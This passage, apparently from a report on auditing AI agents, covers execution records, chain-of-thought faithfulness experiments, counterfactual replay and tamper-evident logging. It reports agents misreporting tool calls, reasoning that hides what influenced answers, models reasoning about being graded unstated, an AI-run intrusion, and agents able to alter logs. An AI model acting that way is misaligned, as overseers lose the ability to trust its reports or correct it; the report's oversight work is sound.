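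Each step combines the tool calls with the agent's own statements of what it intended, what it concluded from the result, and how that affected its next move. In the worked example, an agent investigates failed database connections. It looks up the database's network addresses and finds no problem with them, then checks the listeners, the programs that accept connections, and finds one down. The agent writes a second plan, which the record links to the step that prompted it. The verdict is that a machine ran out of memory, and it lists the steps that support this diagnosis and the explanations the agent ruled out.

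Because the agent writes all this itself, Vispute and Kadam add three independent recorders:

- A program between the agent and each local MCP server logs every request and reply.
- A second recorder logs shell commands, the typed instructions by which software runs programs on a machine.
- A third logs the creation, modification and deletion of files in the agent's working folders.

The agent can read these logs but has no permission to change them. After the run, another program compares them with the agent's account. It looks for logged calls that the agent left out, reported calls that never happened, and differences in the tool's name or the values sent. Comparing the values exposes errors like the reported Montreal search that actually went to Ashburn. A check that only counted calls would have missed this error because the search did happen. The error came from Vispute and Kadam's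 own deployment, though they don't report how often such errors occurred.

The comparison yields a fidelity score between 0 and 1. The score combines the coverage of MCP calls, the coverage of shell commands, the rate at which tool names match, and the rates of invented and hidden calls. The paper gives no formula or weights. It also lists no separate rate for matching inputs, so it isn't clear how far the Montreal error would lower the score.

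A high coverage score can also hide an important mismatch. If the recorders log 100 calls in the optimising agent's run and the agent's account omits only the call that changed the payment limit, coverage is still 99%. An auditor should therefore read the list of mismatches, starting with calls that changed something, rather than set a pass mark for the score.

The recorders also have limits. A program the agent starts appears as one command, whatever it does. The file recorder logs changes to files but not reads, so it wouldn't confirm that an agent had opened the policy memo. A recorder on a local connection captures nothing that happens inside a remote service.

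Even when the recorded tool calls match the independent log, the agent's conclusions can be wrong. In Vispute and Kadam's own example, the agent rules out a network failure, claiming that all machines were reachable and citing its first step. That step only looked up the machines' addresses, which doesn't test whether any of them responds. The tool call would still match the log. A reader can find the mistake by comparing the conclusion with the tool's output, which is a good reason to store both. The comparison can't show whether the agent's stated intention was its real one.

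Vispute and Kadam have not yet carried out their evaluation. They plan to report average fidelity and the types of mismatch, and to have experts rate 50 randomly chosen steps. For now, the Agent Execution Record is a sensible design supported by one telling anecdote. It also relies on the agent to provide the three statements when prompted at every step, and their quality will vary with the prompt.

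### Storage, delay and sampling

Vispute and Kadam have only preliminary estimates of storage use, because they have yet to carry out their planned comparison across 100 real investigations. At the top of their range, records of 500 runs a day would take up about 24 gigabytes a year, compared with about 100 gigabytes for saving the agent's whole state at every step. Either fits on an ordinary laptop. For a company of this size, privacy and monitoring databases' limits on field length are more likely obstacles than the price of storage. An agent that reads long documents or runs thousands of steps would need far more storage.

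Vispute and Kadam don't report how much delay their recorders add. In OpenTelemetry's design, the software can upload content while the agent waits or in the background. Waiting slows every step, but background uploading can lose the latest records if the program crashes. A company can choose between them according to what is at stake in each action. Before a payment, the harness could wait until it has stored the request, so that a crash still leaves a record of the request, though not of its result. For a lookup, background uploading is good enough. Collectors can also lose data. Datadog notes that a past revision changed what OpenTelemetry's collector does by default when its queue overflows, and that much of the advice online is still wrong about it.

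To save money, engineers often keep only a sample of traces. A sample is enough to estimate average speed, but an investigation needs the traces of particular runs. If the company keeps a random 10% of its traces, the chance that it kept those of both the run that changed the limit and the run that made the second payment is 1 in 100. The chance that it also kept the trace of the first payment's run, giving it all three, is 1 in 1,000.

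Choosing traces by their content does better only if whoever writes the rule anticipates the problem. A rule applied at the start of a run can't use what the agent does later. For model calls, OpenTelemetry lists the operation, the provider, the requested model and the server's address and port as useful for deciding which traces to keep, but none of these distinguishes a €14,000 payment from a €14 one. A collector can instead wait for the whole trace and keep the runs that failed or took unusually long. This filter would also miss the double payment, since both transfers succeeded and nothing was slow.

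The company could write a rule that keeps every trace containing a payment or a workflow update, but it would be safer to store the decision record separately from the monitoring data. If tracing software can upload content to separate storage, OpenTelemetry recommends doing so whether or not the sampler keeps the span. Engineers can then discard most traces without losing the context behind each payment, provided the stored content includes the trace identifier and the version of the rules.

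## Establishing why an agent acted

A complete trace of the optimising agent's run would contain the manager's words, the search, the memo and the change of limit, in that order. It would not show whether the memo led the agent to €20,000, or whether the agent already had the number and cited the closest document it could find. To investigate, the company can examine the reasoning that the model wrote before acting, or rerun the decision with something changed.

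### The same action for different reasons

Vispute and Kadam argue that nobody can, in general, faithfully reconstruct an agent's reasons from the saved state of a run. They imagine two runs in which their database agent makes the same tool call to check the listeners and gets the same result. In one run, it makes the call because it is working through the infrastructure layer by layer, and in the other because an error message contained the letters "TNS".

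The argument assumes that the investigator has the complete record, including the full text of every model response. That text may give no reason for the check, or one that the model made up afterwards. The saved result "no listener" also doesn't show how the agent interpreted it. The agent may record how a result changes its plan in one run but not in the next.

Vispute and Kadam claim that trying to recover an agent's reasons won't reliably produce them in a standard form that someone can compare across many runs, though they don't claim that recovery is logically impossible. Their remedy is to make the agent state its intention at every step. This helps a team compare a thousand runs, but it is less useful to an investigator with a single puzzling run, because an agent could write the same sentence whichever reason it had. They accept that the statements are self-reports and may be rationalisations.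 How far to trust the statements therefore depends on how often a model's written reasoning includes the real cause.

### Experiments with planted hints

Reasoning models write out working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this text reveals what influenced an answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as an answer key in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it. The reasoning did so 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

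Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young kept the 10,276 runs in which the model switched to that answer and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The faithfulness rate is

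F = (switched runs whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all switched runs).

It was 69.7% overall, and ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in the earlier experiment and 74.8% in Young's, probably because his hints were more explicit and his judge applied a broader standard. The model may also have changed in between. Classifying the same responses a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. A company therefore can't take a figure from either experiment as the reliability of its own agent. In both experiments, though, models often didn't mention the hint that changed their answer.

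The share of hints acknowledged in the reasoning also varied by type: 79.4% for claims of unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% for citations of a professor's opinion, and 35.5% for claims that the model had given the same answer before. If this carries over to agents, pressure from a manager may be among the causes that written reasoning tends to omit.

Young also searched both the chains of thought and the final answers for keywords. About 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers, which is a large difference even for a crude method. A company that stores only the agent's final answer would lose most of this evidence. Some vendors return only a summary of the chain of thought, so their customers have no original to store.

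*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning also occurs on standard benchmarks, without artificially planted hints. It found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

### Causes that arrive through a tool

The memo reached the optimising agent through a search, whereas most hint experiments put the hint in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, compared the two routes on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, the model is asked about a county vote on resettling refugees and given a cue to the user's political leaning. The cue is either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and the same text appears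 either in the user's message or in a tool's reply.

The experiment uses two rates. The cue-following rate, CFR, is the share of answers that follow the user's preference. The verbalised commitment rate, VCR, is the share of those answers whose reasoning records a decision to tailor the response. Together they give the rate of unverbalised adoption, UAR, in which the answer follows the preference and the reasoning contains no such decision:

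UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR).

For example, if half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning for 40% of those answers does not record the decision, UAR is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

UAR was 0.03 to 0.21 higher on all 15 models when the cue came through a tool. Models also recorded the decision in their reasoning less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Gema and colleagues counted only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue, to reduce the number of answers it would have given anyway.

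Instructing the model to name the source of each piece of information and explain how it affected the answer narrowed the difference between the two routes on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the difference narrowed mainly because the reasoning recorded cues from the user's message less reliably. Vispute and Kadam's format relies on similar instructions, so a company that adopts it should test whether those instructions work on its own model.

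Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, score how much each answer was tailored to the user. Its scores would rank a tailored answer above an untailored one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Access to the chain of thought improved the scores slightly when the cue was in the user's message. When the cue came through a tool, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

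These questions concern political and ethical opinions, and the researchers wrote the tool call into the transcript instead of letting the model decide whether to search. An agent that looks up payment policy may behave differently. But the result held for every model tested, and agents get much of their information through tools.

The optimising agent cited the memo, but the memo may not have influenced its choice. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines an explanation as unfaithful if it omits a factor that changed the decision or mentions one that didn't. The test is to change one factor in the input, then check whether the decision changed and whether the explanation mentions that factor. Experiments that keep only the runs where a hint changed the answer can't detect explanations that mention a factor with no effect.

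Written reasoning can also be accurate yet play no part in producing the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether 16 models needed their written steps. On each of six tasks, at most 15% of Claude Opus's steps were necessary, though its accuracy was 86–96%. The tasks included judging the sentiment of a sentence, which a strong model can probably do without writing out steps. A decision that draws on several documents may depend more on them.

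The public evidence on the strongest closed models comes largely from their vendors. Anthropic describes the verbalised reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 as a good reflection of its later behaviour. This doesn't establish that the reasoning gives the cause of that behaviour, since an agent can say it will change a limit, change it, and still give the wrong reason. In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic says that both models reason about being graded without always verbalising it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitorability, roughly how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, was lower in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol.

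### Reasons as case notes

Vispute and Kadam still want agents to record their reasons. They compare these records to doctors' case notes, which hospitals use for audits even though the notes are also self-reported. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but a doctor can be questioned about a note and can lose their licence, while a model asked the same question later may simply generate another plausible account.

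Their better argument is that an investigator can check stated reasons against behaviour. If an agent writes that it will rule out a fault in the address system, the log should contain an address lookup. If the optimising agent writes "confirming that the policy is still in force" but never opens anything with an expiry date, the company can tell that the statement is false without knowing what happened inside the model. Over many runs, a company can also compare the agent's stated confidence with experts' verdicts. These checks go further than the fidelity score, which tests only the agent's account of its tool calls.

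These tests work only for reasons that imply some further action. "I chose €20,000 because the memo permits it" implies none, since the agent has already found the memo and changed the limit. To test that reason, the company has to remove the memo and see whether the agent still chooses €20,000.

### Kinds of replay

Replay means running a recorded decision again, but people also use the word for stepping through a recording. These procedures answer different questions.

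| Procedure | What happens | What the company can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Re-reading | A person steps through the recorded outputs, and no model runs | What the agent did and wrote |
| Rerun with the same input | The model receives the stored context again | How often it makes the same choice |
| Rerun with one change | One item changes, and recorded tool results replace the live tools | Whether that item affects the choice |

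Vispute and Kadam call the first mode "narrate". Their "mock" mode is a rerun with recorded tool results and a different model or prompt. Their third mode, "live", runs the original plan on real systems. It can confirm that a repair worked, but it's a poor way to explain an old decision because the data will have changed. In the invoice case, it could also pay the supplier a third time.

Recorded results cover only the actions the agent took in the original run. If the company deletes the memo, the optimising agent may search again with different words, and the record will contain no result for that search. The company can stop the run there and count it as one in which the agent didn't change the limit at that step, or it can make up a search result, in which case the outcome depends partly on the made-up result.

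Where the rerun starts also affects the result. Suppose the agent had searched for "approval for €20,000 limit". If the rerun starts just after the search, deleting the memo may have little effect because the query, still in the context, already contains the number. Starting before the search also lets the company count how often the agent proposes €20,000 before it has read anything.

The company can alter the agent's reasoning as well as its inputs. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one reasoning step with a contradictory one and has the agent regenerate the steps that follow. For example, the company could replace "the memo permits €20,000" with "the memo has expired". If the agent still raises the limit, the original sentence probably had little influence on that decision.

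### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

A model often produces different text from the same context even at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) explains why.

Computers store most fractional numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0 because rounding the first sum removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A language model does a vast number of such additions to score each possible next token.

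A model server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. To keep the hardware fully occupied, the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, which slightly changes the token scores. If two tokens are almost tied, this can reverse their order, and every later token is then based on different preceding text. The approving agent's output could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment, which the company's record can't include.

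Thinking Machines Lab found that a typical language model's calculations give identical results whenever the whole batch of requests is identical. Many engineers had blamed differing results on parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that this order plays no part in those calculations.

In its main test, a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

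Adding the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size fixes this. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the software runs more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version, and 42 after an improvement. The results may still differ between graphics chips or software versions, so a company that runs its own model should record which chip and software version it used. A company that rents a model depends on the vendor to apply the fix.

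A deterministic server would also let the company check its record. If the company reruns the stored context with the same model, settings and random seed and gets different text, something in the record is wrong or missing. But even on such a server, one rerun without the memo wouldn't be conclusive. Deleting the memo changes the wording of the context as well as the information in it, and if the agent's choice was a near tie, a trivial change of wording could reverse it.

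### Estimating the influence of one input

Since outputs vary, the company needs many runs. It can run the decision N times with the memo and N times without it, using the original sampling settings, and count how often the agent raises the limit. If the two rates are p₁ and p₀, the estimated influence of the memo is p₁ − p₀. An approximate 95% interval is

(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/N + p₀(1 − p₀)/N ].

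This resembles the causal contribution κ that Hu and colleagues define, but it concerns an input's contribution to an action instead of a party's contribution to a harm. The company can estimate it from data, which it cannot do for κ.

The following numbers are invented. In 100 runs with the memo, the agent raises the limit 80 times. In 100 runs without it, the agent does so 50 times. The estimated influence is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.43. The same rates would mean much less with fewer runs:

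| Runs of each kind | Limit raised with memo | Limit raised without memo | Estimated influence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 0.30 | −0.10 to 0.70 |
| 100 | 80 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.17 to 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 500 | 0.30 | 0.26 to 0.34 |

With ten runs of each kind, the company couldn't rule out that the memo had no effect, or even that it made the change less likely. The formula is also unreliable with so few runs or when a rate is close to 0 or 1, so a statistician would use a more exact method in those cases.

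In this example the memo matters, but the agent still raises the limit in half the runs without it. The company should next test the manager's message, perhaps by replacing "cut the backlog" with "cut the backlog without changing payment controls". If the agent had instead raised the limit in only three of 100 runs with the original context, either the original action was a rare outcome or the rerun differs from the original, for example because an alias now points to another model.

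An average over reruns doesn't show whether the memo was decisive in the original run. Of the 80 reruns in which the agent raised the limit with the memo, at most 50 would have gone the same way without it, so the memo was decisive in at least 30, or 37.5%. It could have been decisive in as many as 50, or 62.5%, if it also deterred the agent from raising the limit in the 20 reruns where the limit stayed the same. The chance that the memo was decisive in the original run is therefore between 37.5% and 62.5%, before allowing for sampling error. More reruns would make both bounds more precise but wouldn't close the gap between them.

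The company also has to decide what "without the memo" means. It can delete the memo to test whether the document mattered, or replace it with a copy marked "expired" to test whether the agent would have respected the expiry date, which may be more useful to know. If an email in the context also mentioned a €20,000 limit, deleting only one of the two documents might change nothing, even though the agent relied on both. The company would have to delete both to detect that reliance.

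### Using the model's own probabilities

If the company can read the model's token probabilities, it may need far fewer runs. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) reveal the history to the model piece by piece and measure how likely it was to produce the recorded action at each step. Each piece's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. For example, if the change of limit had a probability of 0.1 before the memo appeared and 0.6 afterwards, the memo's score would be log 0.6 − log 0.1, or about 1.8.

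Qian and colleagues then score the sentences within the most influential pieces. "Drop" measures how much the log-probability falls when they remove a sentence. "Hold" compares the log-probability given that sentence alone with the log-probability given the whole history up to that point. They add the two:

- Drop = log p(action | history) − log p(action | history without the sentence)
- Hold = log p(action | the sentence alone) − log p(action | history)

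The term for the full history cancels out of the sum, so it compares the sentence on its own with everything else. A sentence that works only in combination with others can therefore get a low score. For example, "Limits may be raised to €20,000" might not lead the agent to make the change without the manager's instruction, yet deleting it might prevent the change. An auditor would do better to look at Drop separately.

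The method was tried on eight runs built by hand with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Unlike methods for finding the step that caused a failure, it also applies to runs where nothing visibly went wrong. In one run, an assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method gave its highest score to an earlier message in which the user reported ignoring the assistant's advice, buying an expensive laptop and making money from it. This explanation is believable, but eight hand-built cases don't show how often the method would find the right one in a real company. The method also needs access to token probabilities, which a company has if it runs an open-weight model but may not get from a vendor.

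### After the vendor retires the model

After a vendor withdraws a model, the company can still reread its records, but a customer without continued access can no longer measure p₁ and p₀.

Testing a successor model is a poor way to establish why the original model acted. Vispute and Kadam designed mock replay partly for upgrades, and describe running past investigations through a new model to see whether it reaches the same verdicts. A company can learn from this how the new model would handle an old case, but the old model may have relied on an expired memo that the new one ignores.

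A company can prepare for this by using an open-weight model for its most consequential decisions and keeping copies of the parameters and the software that runs them, along with a note of the hardware. Alternatively, it can run the tests as soon as the agent makes a change. Changes to a payment limit should be rare, so the company could rerun each one 100 times with the document that the agent cites and 100 times without it, and store the outputs with the decision record. In the invoice case, the company would have had four days before the double payment to notice that the agent raised the limit in half the runs without the memo.

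## Protecting records from alteration and loss

The company keeps the log of the double payment on its own computers, where the people with the most reason to change it may also be able to. A manager might want to hide who gave the optimising agent its authority, and an intruder might want to hide a break-in. An agent could also alter the log if its permissions cover the log's folder.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) treat the logger (the system that keeps the log) as completely untrusted. They consider it impractical to stop such a logger from altering or destroying its own records, so they aim to make the log tamper-evident, meaning that any alteration can be detected. Their design relies on at least one honest auditor. Earlier work assumed that the logger is honest until someone takes it over, and protected only the records made before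 then. That assumption suits an outside break-in, but in the invoice case the log's own administrators may have something to hide from the start, so Crosby and Wallach's assumption is safer.

### A hash chain on three records

A fingerprint, or hash, can protect a whole log if each one also covers the hash before it. If rᵢ is record number i, H is the function that computes a hash, and ‖ joins two texts end to end, then

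hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ).

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple log built on this principle, with the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a hash before the first record. The log uses SHA-256, a standard function with a 32-byte output. In the example below, the hashes are invented and shortened to four characters. Someone has edited record 2 to name the finance director instead of the optimising agent.

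| Original record | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manager tells the optimising agent to "cut the backlog" | 3f1a | 3f1a |
| 2. Optimising agent raises the limit to €20,000 | 9c07 | 41b8 |
| 3. Approving agent pays €14,000 | e25d | 7d90 |

A checking program recomputes the hashes in order and reports the first mismatch, at record 2. If the editor replaces 9c07 with 41b8, the first mismatch moves to record 3. If the editor also replaces e25d with 7d90, the file is consistent again and the check passes. Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone who can edit the file can replace the hashes this way. Only someone who kept a copy of e25d elsewhere could tell that the log had changed.

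Removing the latest records is even easier. If someone deletes record 3, the other two still match their hashes, and nothing in the file shows that a third existed.

### Signatures

A digital signature prevents anyone without the private key from resealing an altered log. The signer uses that key to compute a code from the latest hash, and anyone can check the code with the matching public key. An agent without the private key could rewrite the log and compute a new final hash, but it couldn't sign that hash.

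This protection fails if the agent can read the key, for instance because the harness keeps it in a settings file. The company should put the key in a separate signing service that never releases it. That service should also store the last hash it signed and reject anything that doesn't extend the same history. Otherwise the agent could alter the log and have the service sign it.

A signature gives outsiders little protection against the company, which controls the key and can sign a rewritten log. But if an auditor holds two signed hashes that can't belong to the same history, the company has to admit that it issued both or lost control of its key.

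Someone who steals the signing key can sign false records from then on. Some systems limit the damage by regularly replacing the key and destroying the old one, so that the thief can't forge records from before the current key was introduced.

### Merkle trees

Suppose the supplier's accountant wants proof that the company logged the second €14,000 payment. With a hash chain, the company would have to supply every later record, including records of payments to other suppliers, to connect that payment to the latest hash.

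A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For four records, the calculation is:

- a = H(r₁), b = H(r₂), c = H(r₃), d = H(r₄)
- p = H(a ‖ b), q = H(c ‖ d)
- root = H(p ‖ q)

To prove that r₃ belongs to the log, the company shows the accountant r₃, d and p. The accountant computes c, then q, then the root, and compares that root with the one the company signed earlier. The other records stay private as long as nobody can guess their content from the hashes.

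Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. In July 2026, an AI-run intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, took roughly 17,600 actions over five days, according to Brian Kuan, a software developer quoted in Help Net Security's *Halo-record*. If each action were one record, a proof for any of them would need at most 15 hashes, since 2¹⁵ is 32,768. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof would take up at most 480 bytes. For a log of 80 million records, Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a proof of about 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

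The tree also lets an auditor check that a log has only grown. Suppose the log contained r₁ and r₂ on Monday, when its root was p, and the company added r₃ and r₄ by Friday. The company gives the auditor q, the combined hash of r₃ and r₄. If H(p ‖ q) equals Friday's root, the first two records haven't changed since Monday. A company that went back to a copy from before Monday and continued it with different records couldn't pass this check.

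Certificate Transparency uses both kinds of proof on a large scale. Websites identify themselves to browsers with certificates, and a wrongly issued one could let somebody impersonate a site. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where site owners can look for any they never requested. *Right to History* (2026) reports that the system now protects billions of certificates, and the paper applies the same structure to the actions of AI agents. Website owners can watch a public log and have good reason to, but outsiders can't watch a company's private payment log.

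These proofs are useless if nobody examines the log. Crosby and Wallach therefore want every hash that the logger issues to have some chance of being audited. Random checks work well against repeated tampering. If each alteration has a one in ten chance of detection, the chance that 50 alterations all escape is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But a single alteration is enough to change the record of who raised the payment limit, and it would escape nine times out of ten. The company should therefore have an auditor check every workflow update instead of a sample.

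### Deleted records and witnesses

Kuan's halo-record is an open-source package that runs inside an agent's software and records the agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals in a hash chain. It also accepts records from OpenTelemetry, MCP servers and gateways. Anyone with the file can check it without a key or an account. But as Help Net Security points out, the owner can delete a whole day's records and reseal the chain, and the file will still be consistent.

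An auditor can detect the deletion only if an outside party, called a witness, stored the number of records and the latest hash beforehand. Suppose the witness stored "3 records, e25d" on the day of the double payment, and the log has 500 records by the time an auditor arrives. The auditor recomputes the chain up to record 3 and compares the resulting hash with e25d. If the company has deleted record 2 and resealed the chain, the hashes won't match, even if it added a harmless record to restore the count.

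The auditor has to get those numbers directly from the witness, because otherwise the company could keep two logs and show one to the witness and the other to the auditor. Crosby and Wallach guard against this by having auditors compare the hashes they have received.

The company can still rewrite anything it has logged since the witness last stored a hash. If the witness stores one every midnight, the company has 23 hours to rewrite the record of a change made at 1 a.m. It could close most of that gap by sending the witness a new hash after every payment and workflow update.

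A witness that the company runs itself proves nothing to a customer. Kuan benefits from this argument because he plans to fund his work by selling a hosted witness service, but it is correct. Crosby and Wallach suggest an alternative to such a service, which is to publish the latest hash in a newspaper. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) offers another. It groups an agent's records in Merkle trees and anchors them on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and that is very hard to rewrite. Halo-record is at an early stage, and Kuan says its users are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

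A witness can prove that records are missing but can't restore them, so the company needs a second copy of its log, preferably managed by a different administrator and kept in storage that blocks overwriting for a fixed period. Kuan says that investigators could retrieve only some of the agent's logs after the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Missing and false records

None of these defences can show that the company recorded every event. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals and protects only the events that reach the recorder. If the harness never logs the change of limit, the chain runs straight from the manager's instruction to the payment, every hash still matches, and the witness still confirms them all.

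The company can reduce this risk by blocking any action that has not first been logged. Browsers can enforce certificate logging in this way, by rejecting any certificate without evidence that a log has accepted it. Similarly, a payment service could refuse a transfer unless the request came with a signed receipt from the log. This would cover every payment through that service, but not payments that an employee makes on the bank's website. Someone has to check for those by comparing the log with the bank statement.

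A record can also be false from the start. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious client, a program that sends events to the log, could "insert garbage". If the optimising agent wrongly writes that the memo is still in force, the chain will preserve that false statement. A witnessed hash still shows that the statement existed by the time the witness stored the hash. If that was before anyone discovered the double payment, nobody can have made up the statement afterwards as an excuse. To check whether the statement was true, the company needs a copy of the memo.

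Halo-record keeps hashes and redacted summaries instead of the raw values, so it doesn't supply that copy. Its redaction looks for common patterns of secrets and personal data, so it could miss a supplier's details in an unusual format.

### The cost in time

Hash chains add very little delay. In its own benchmark, *AuditWeave* (2026), a logging library for AI-assisted work, took 22.42 microseconds to log each event with the chain and 0.24 without it. That is 93 times as long, but 17,600 records would take only about 0.4 seconds. By comparison, a single model call or document search typically takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

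Signatures take more computing time. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing. Even at the slower rate, it would process 17,600 records in about ten seconds. Waiting for an outside witness could take longer, so *Agent Flight Recorder* does its anchoring in the background.

Developers' own benchmarks deserve some caution. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports that an audit of its code found a counting error that had produced accuracy scores above 100%. However, even a tenfold error in *AuditWeave*'s figure would make no practical difference to an agent that pays invoices.

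### Erasing personal data from a permanent log

An invoice from a self-employed supplier contains personal data, such as a name and bank details. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company must erase this data once it has served its purpose and any legal retention period has ended. But if the company deletes a record from the chain, nobody can recompute the hash at that point in the chain.

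The simplest solution is to keep the content outside the chain. The chained record contains the time, the type of event, a reference to the content and a hash of it. When the company deletes an invoice, the hash stays in place and the chain still passes its check. An auditor can see that the invoice existed but not what it contained.

A plain hash of a bank account number x may still identify the supplier, since anyone with the supplier list can hash each number on it and find the match. To prevent this, the company adds a salt, a long random value s, before hashing, so the chain contains H(s ‖ x) instead of H(x). The company keeps s with the content and deletes both together. After that, anyone testing account numbers would also have to guess s, which is infeasible if s is 32 random bytes.

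Alternatively, the company can encrypt the content and later destroy the key. This is useful when the content is in many backups, because destroying the key makes every copy unreadable at once. It fails if someone has kept a copy of the key or if the encryption is eventually broken.

An agent's context is harder to handle because it mixes data about many people. The approving agent's list of recent payments may name dozens of suppliers. If the company encrypts the whole context with one key, it can't erase one supplier's data without losing the rest. It could instead give each entry its own salt and combine the entries' hashes in a small Merkle tree. It could then delete one entry but keep its hash, so an auditor could still verify the others.

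A company that is allowed to erase records can also use that as an excuse to destroy evidence. Crosby and Wallach propose a check called safe deletion. A record can carry a label such as "keep", and every point above it in the Merkle tree carries the label too. When the company removes a branch of the tree, an auditor can confirm that it contained nothing marked "keep". The method also works with amounts. If each point shows the largest payment beneath it, an auditor can ask for all payments above €5,000 and verify that the company has included every one it logged. The labels have to be right when the record enters the log, and the company can't add a new kind of label to an old log. It should also log each erasure as a new event, with the reason and the person who ordered it.

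### Whether a hash is still personal data

According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, a hash can still be personal data even if nobody can turn it back into the original. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), adopted in final form in July, treat even a salted hash or a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key, as personal data. The same applies to encrypted personal data. The guidelines generally consider a hash with neither salt nor key insufficient protection on a public blockchain.

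Once the company deletes the salt or key, the hash "should not be linkable to the original data", if the secret was strong and never leaked and nobody has broken the hash function. The company must also delete the original data and anything else that would identify the person. The hash left in the chain then has no meaning of its own and serves only to verify the other records. The EDPB warns that this is difficult to achieve in practice and that technical impossibility is no excuse for failing to comply.

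The guidelines accept a keyed hash as proof that data exists when personal data must go on a blockchain, but they later advise against recording hashed data there at all. This probably means that a keyed hash is a fallback for when the company can't keep the data off the chain completely.

These guidelines concern blockchains, and parts of them don't apply to a chain run by a single organisation. A private hash chain on the company's server is even less like the systems they cover. But the GDPR's definition of personal data doesn't depend on the technology, so the company can't assume its hashes are exempt.

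The same hash can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) treat data as anonymous for a party if the chance of that party identifying the person, by means it is reasonably likely to use, is insignificant, though not necessarily zero. The guidelines are a draft, open for comment until 30 October 2026 according to Berlin's data-protection authority (Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte, 2026).

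On this test, a hash of an account number is personal data for the company, which has the supplier list, but might be anonymous for a witness that has no such list and no likely way to get one. Under the draft, however, if one party processes data on behalf of another, whether the data is personal is judged from the other party's perspective. A hosted witness that stores hashes on the company's instructions could therefore be handling personal data even if it can't identify anyone.

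Frequent witnessing creates a further risk, because a witness that receives a hash after every payment has both hᵢ₋₁ and hᵢ and can test guesses about the one record between them. The company should therefore salt every record before adding it to the chain, even if it keeps the invoices elsewhere. It should also be cautious about using a public blockchain, which the EDPB considers appropriate only where the purpose requires public access. An independent witness can detect the same deletions as a blockchain and can delete its stored hashes when the company no longer needs them.

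## Linking an action to an identity and an authority

Even a log that nobody has altered may not show who changed the payment limit. Suppose the entry reads "user: finance-manager, automatic payment limit set to 20000", with a time of 1 a.m. The manager may have made the change, an agent may have used the manager's login, or an agent may have used a permission of its own while working for the manager. The "user" field runs together four separate facts:

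| Fact | In the invoice case | What the company can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The software that acted | The optimising agent, in a particular version | Repair or withdraw that version |
| The running instance | The run that started that night | Find its trace, or stop it if it is still running |
| The principal | The manager | Ask what the instruction meant |
| The permission | The right to edit payment settings | Find out who granted it, and revoke it |

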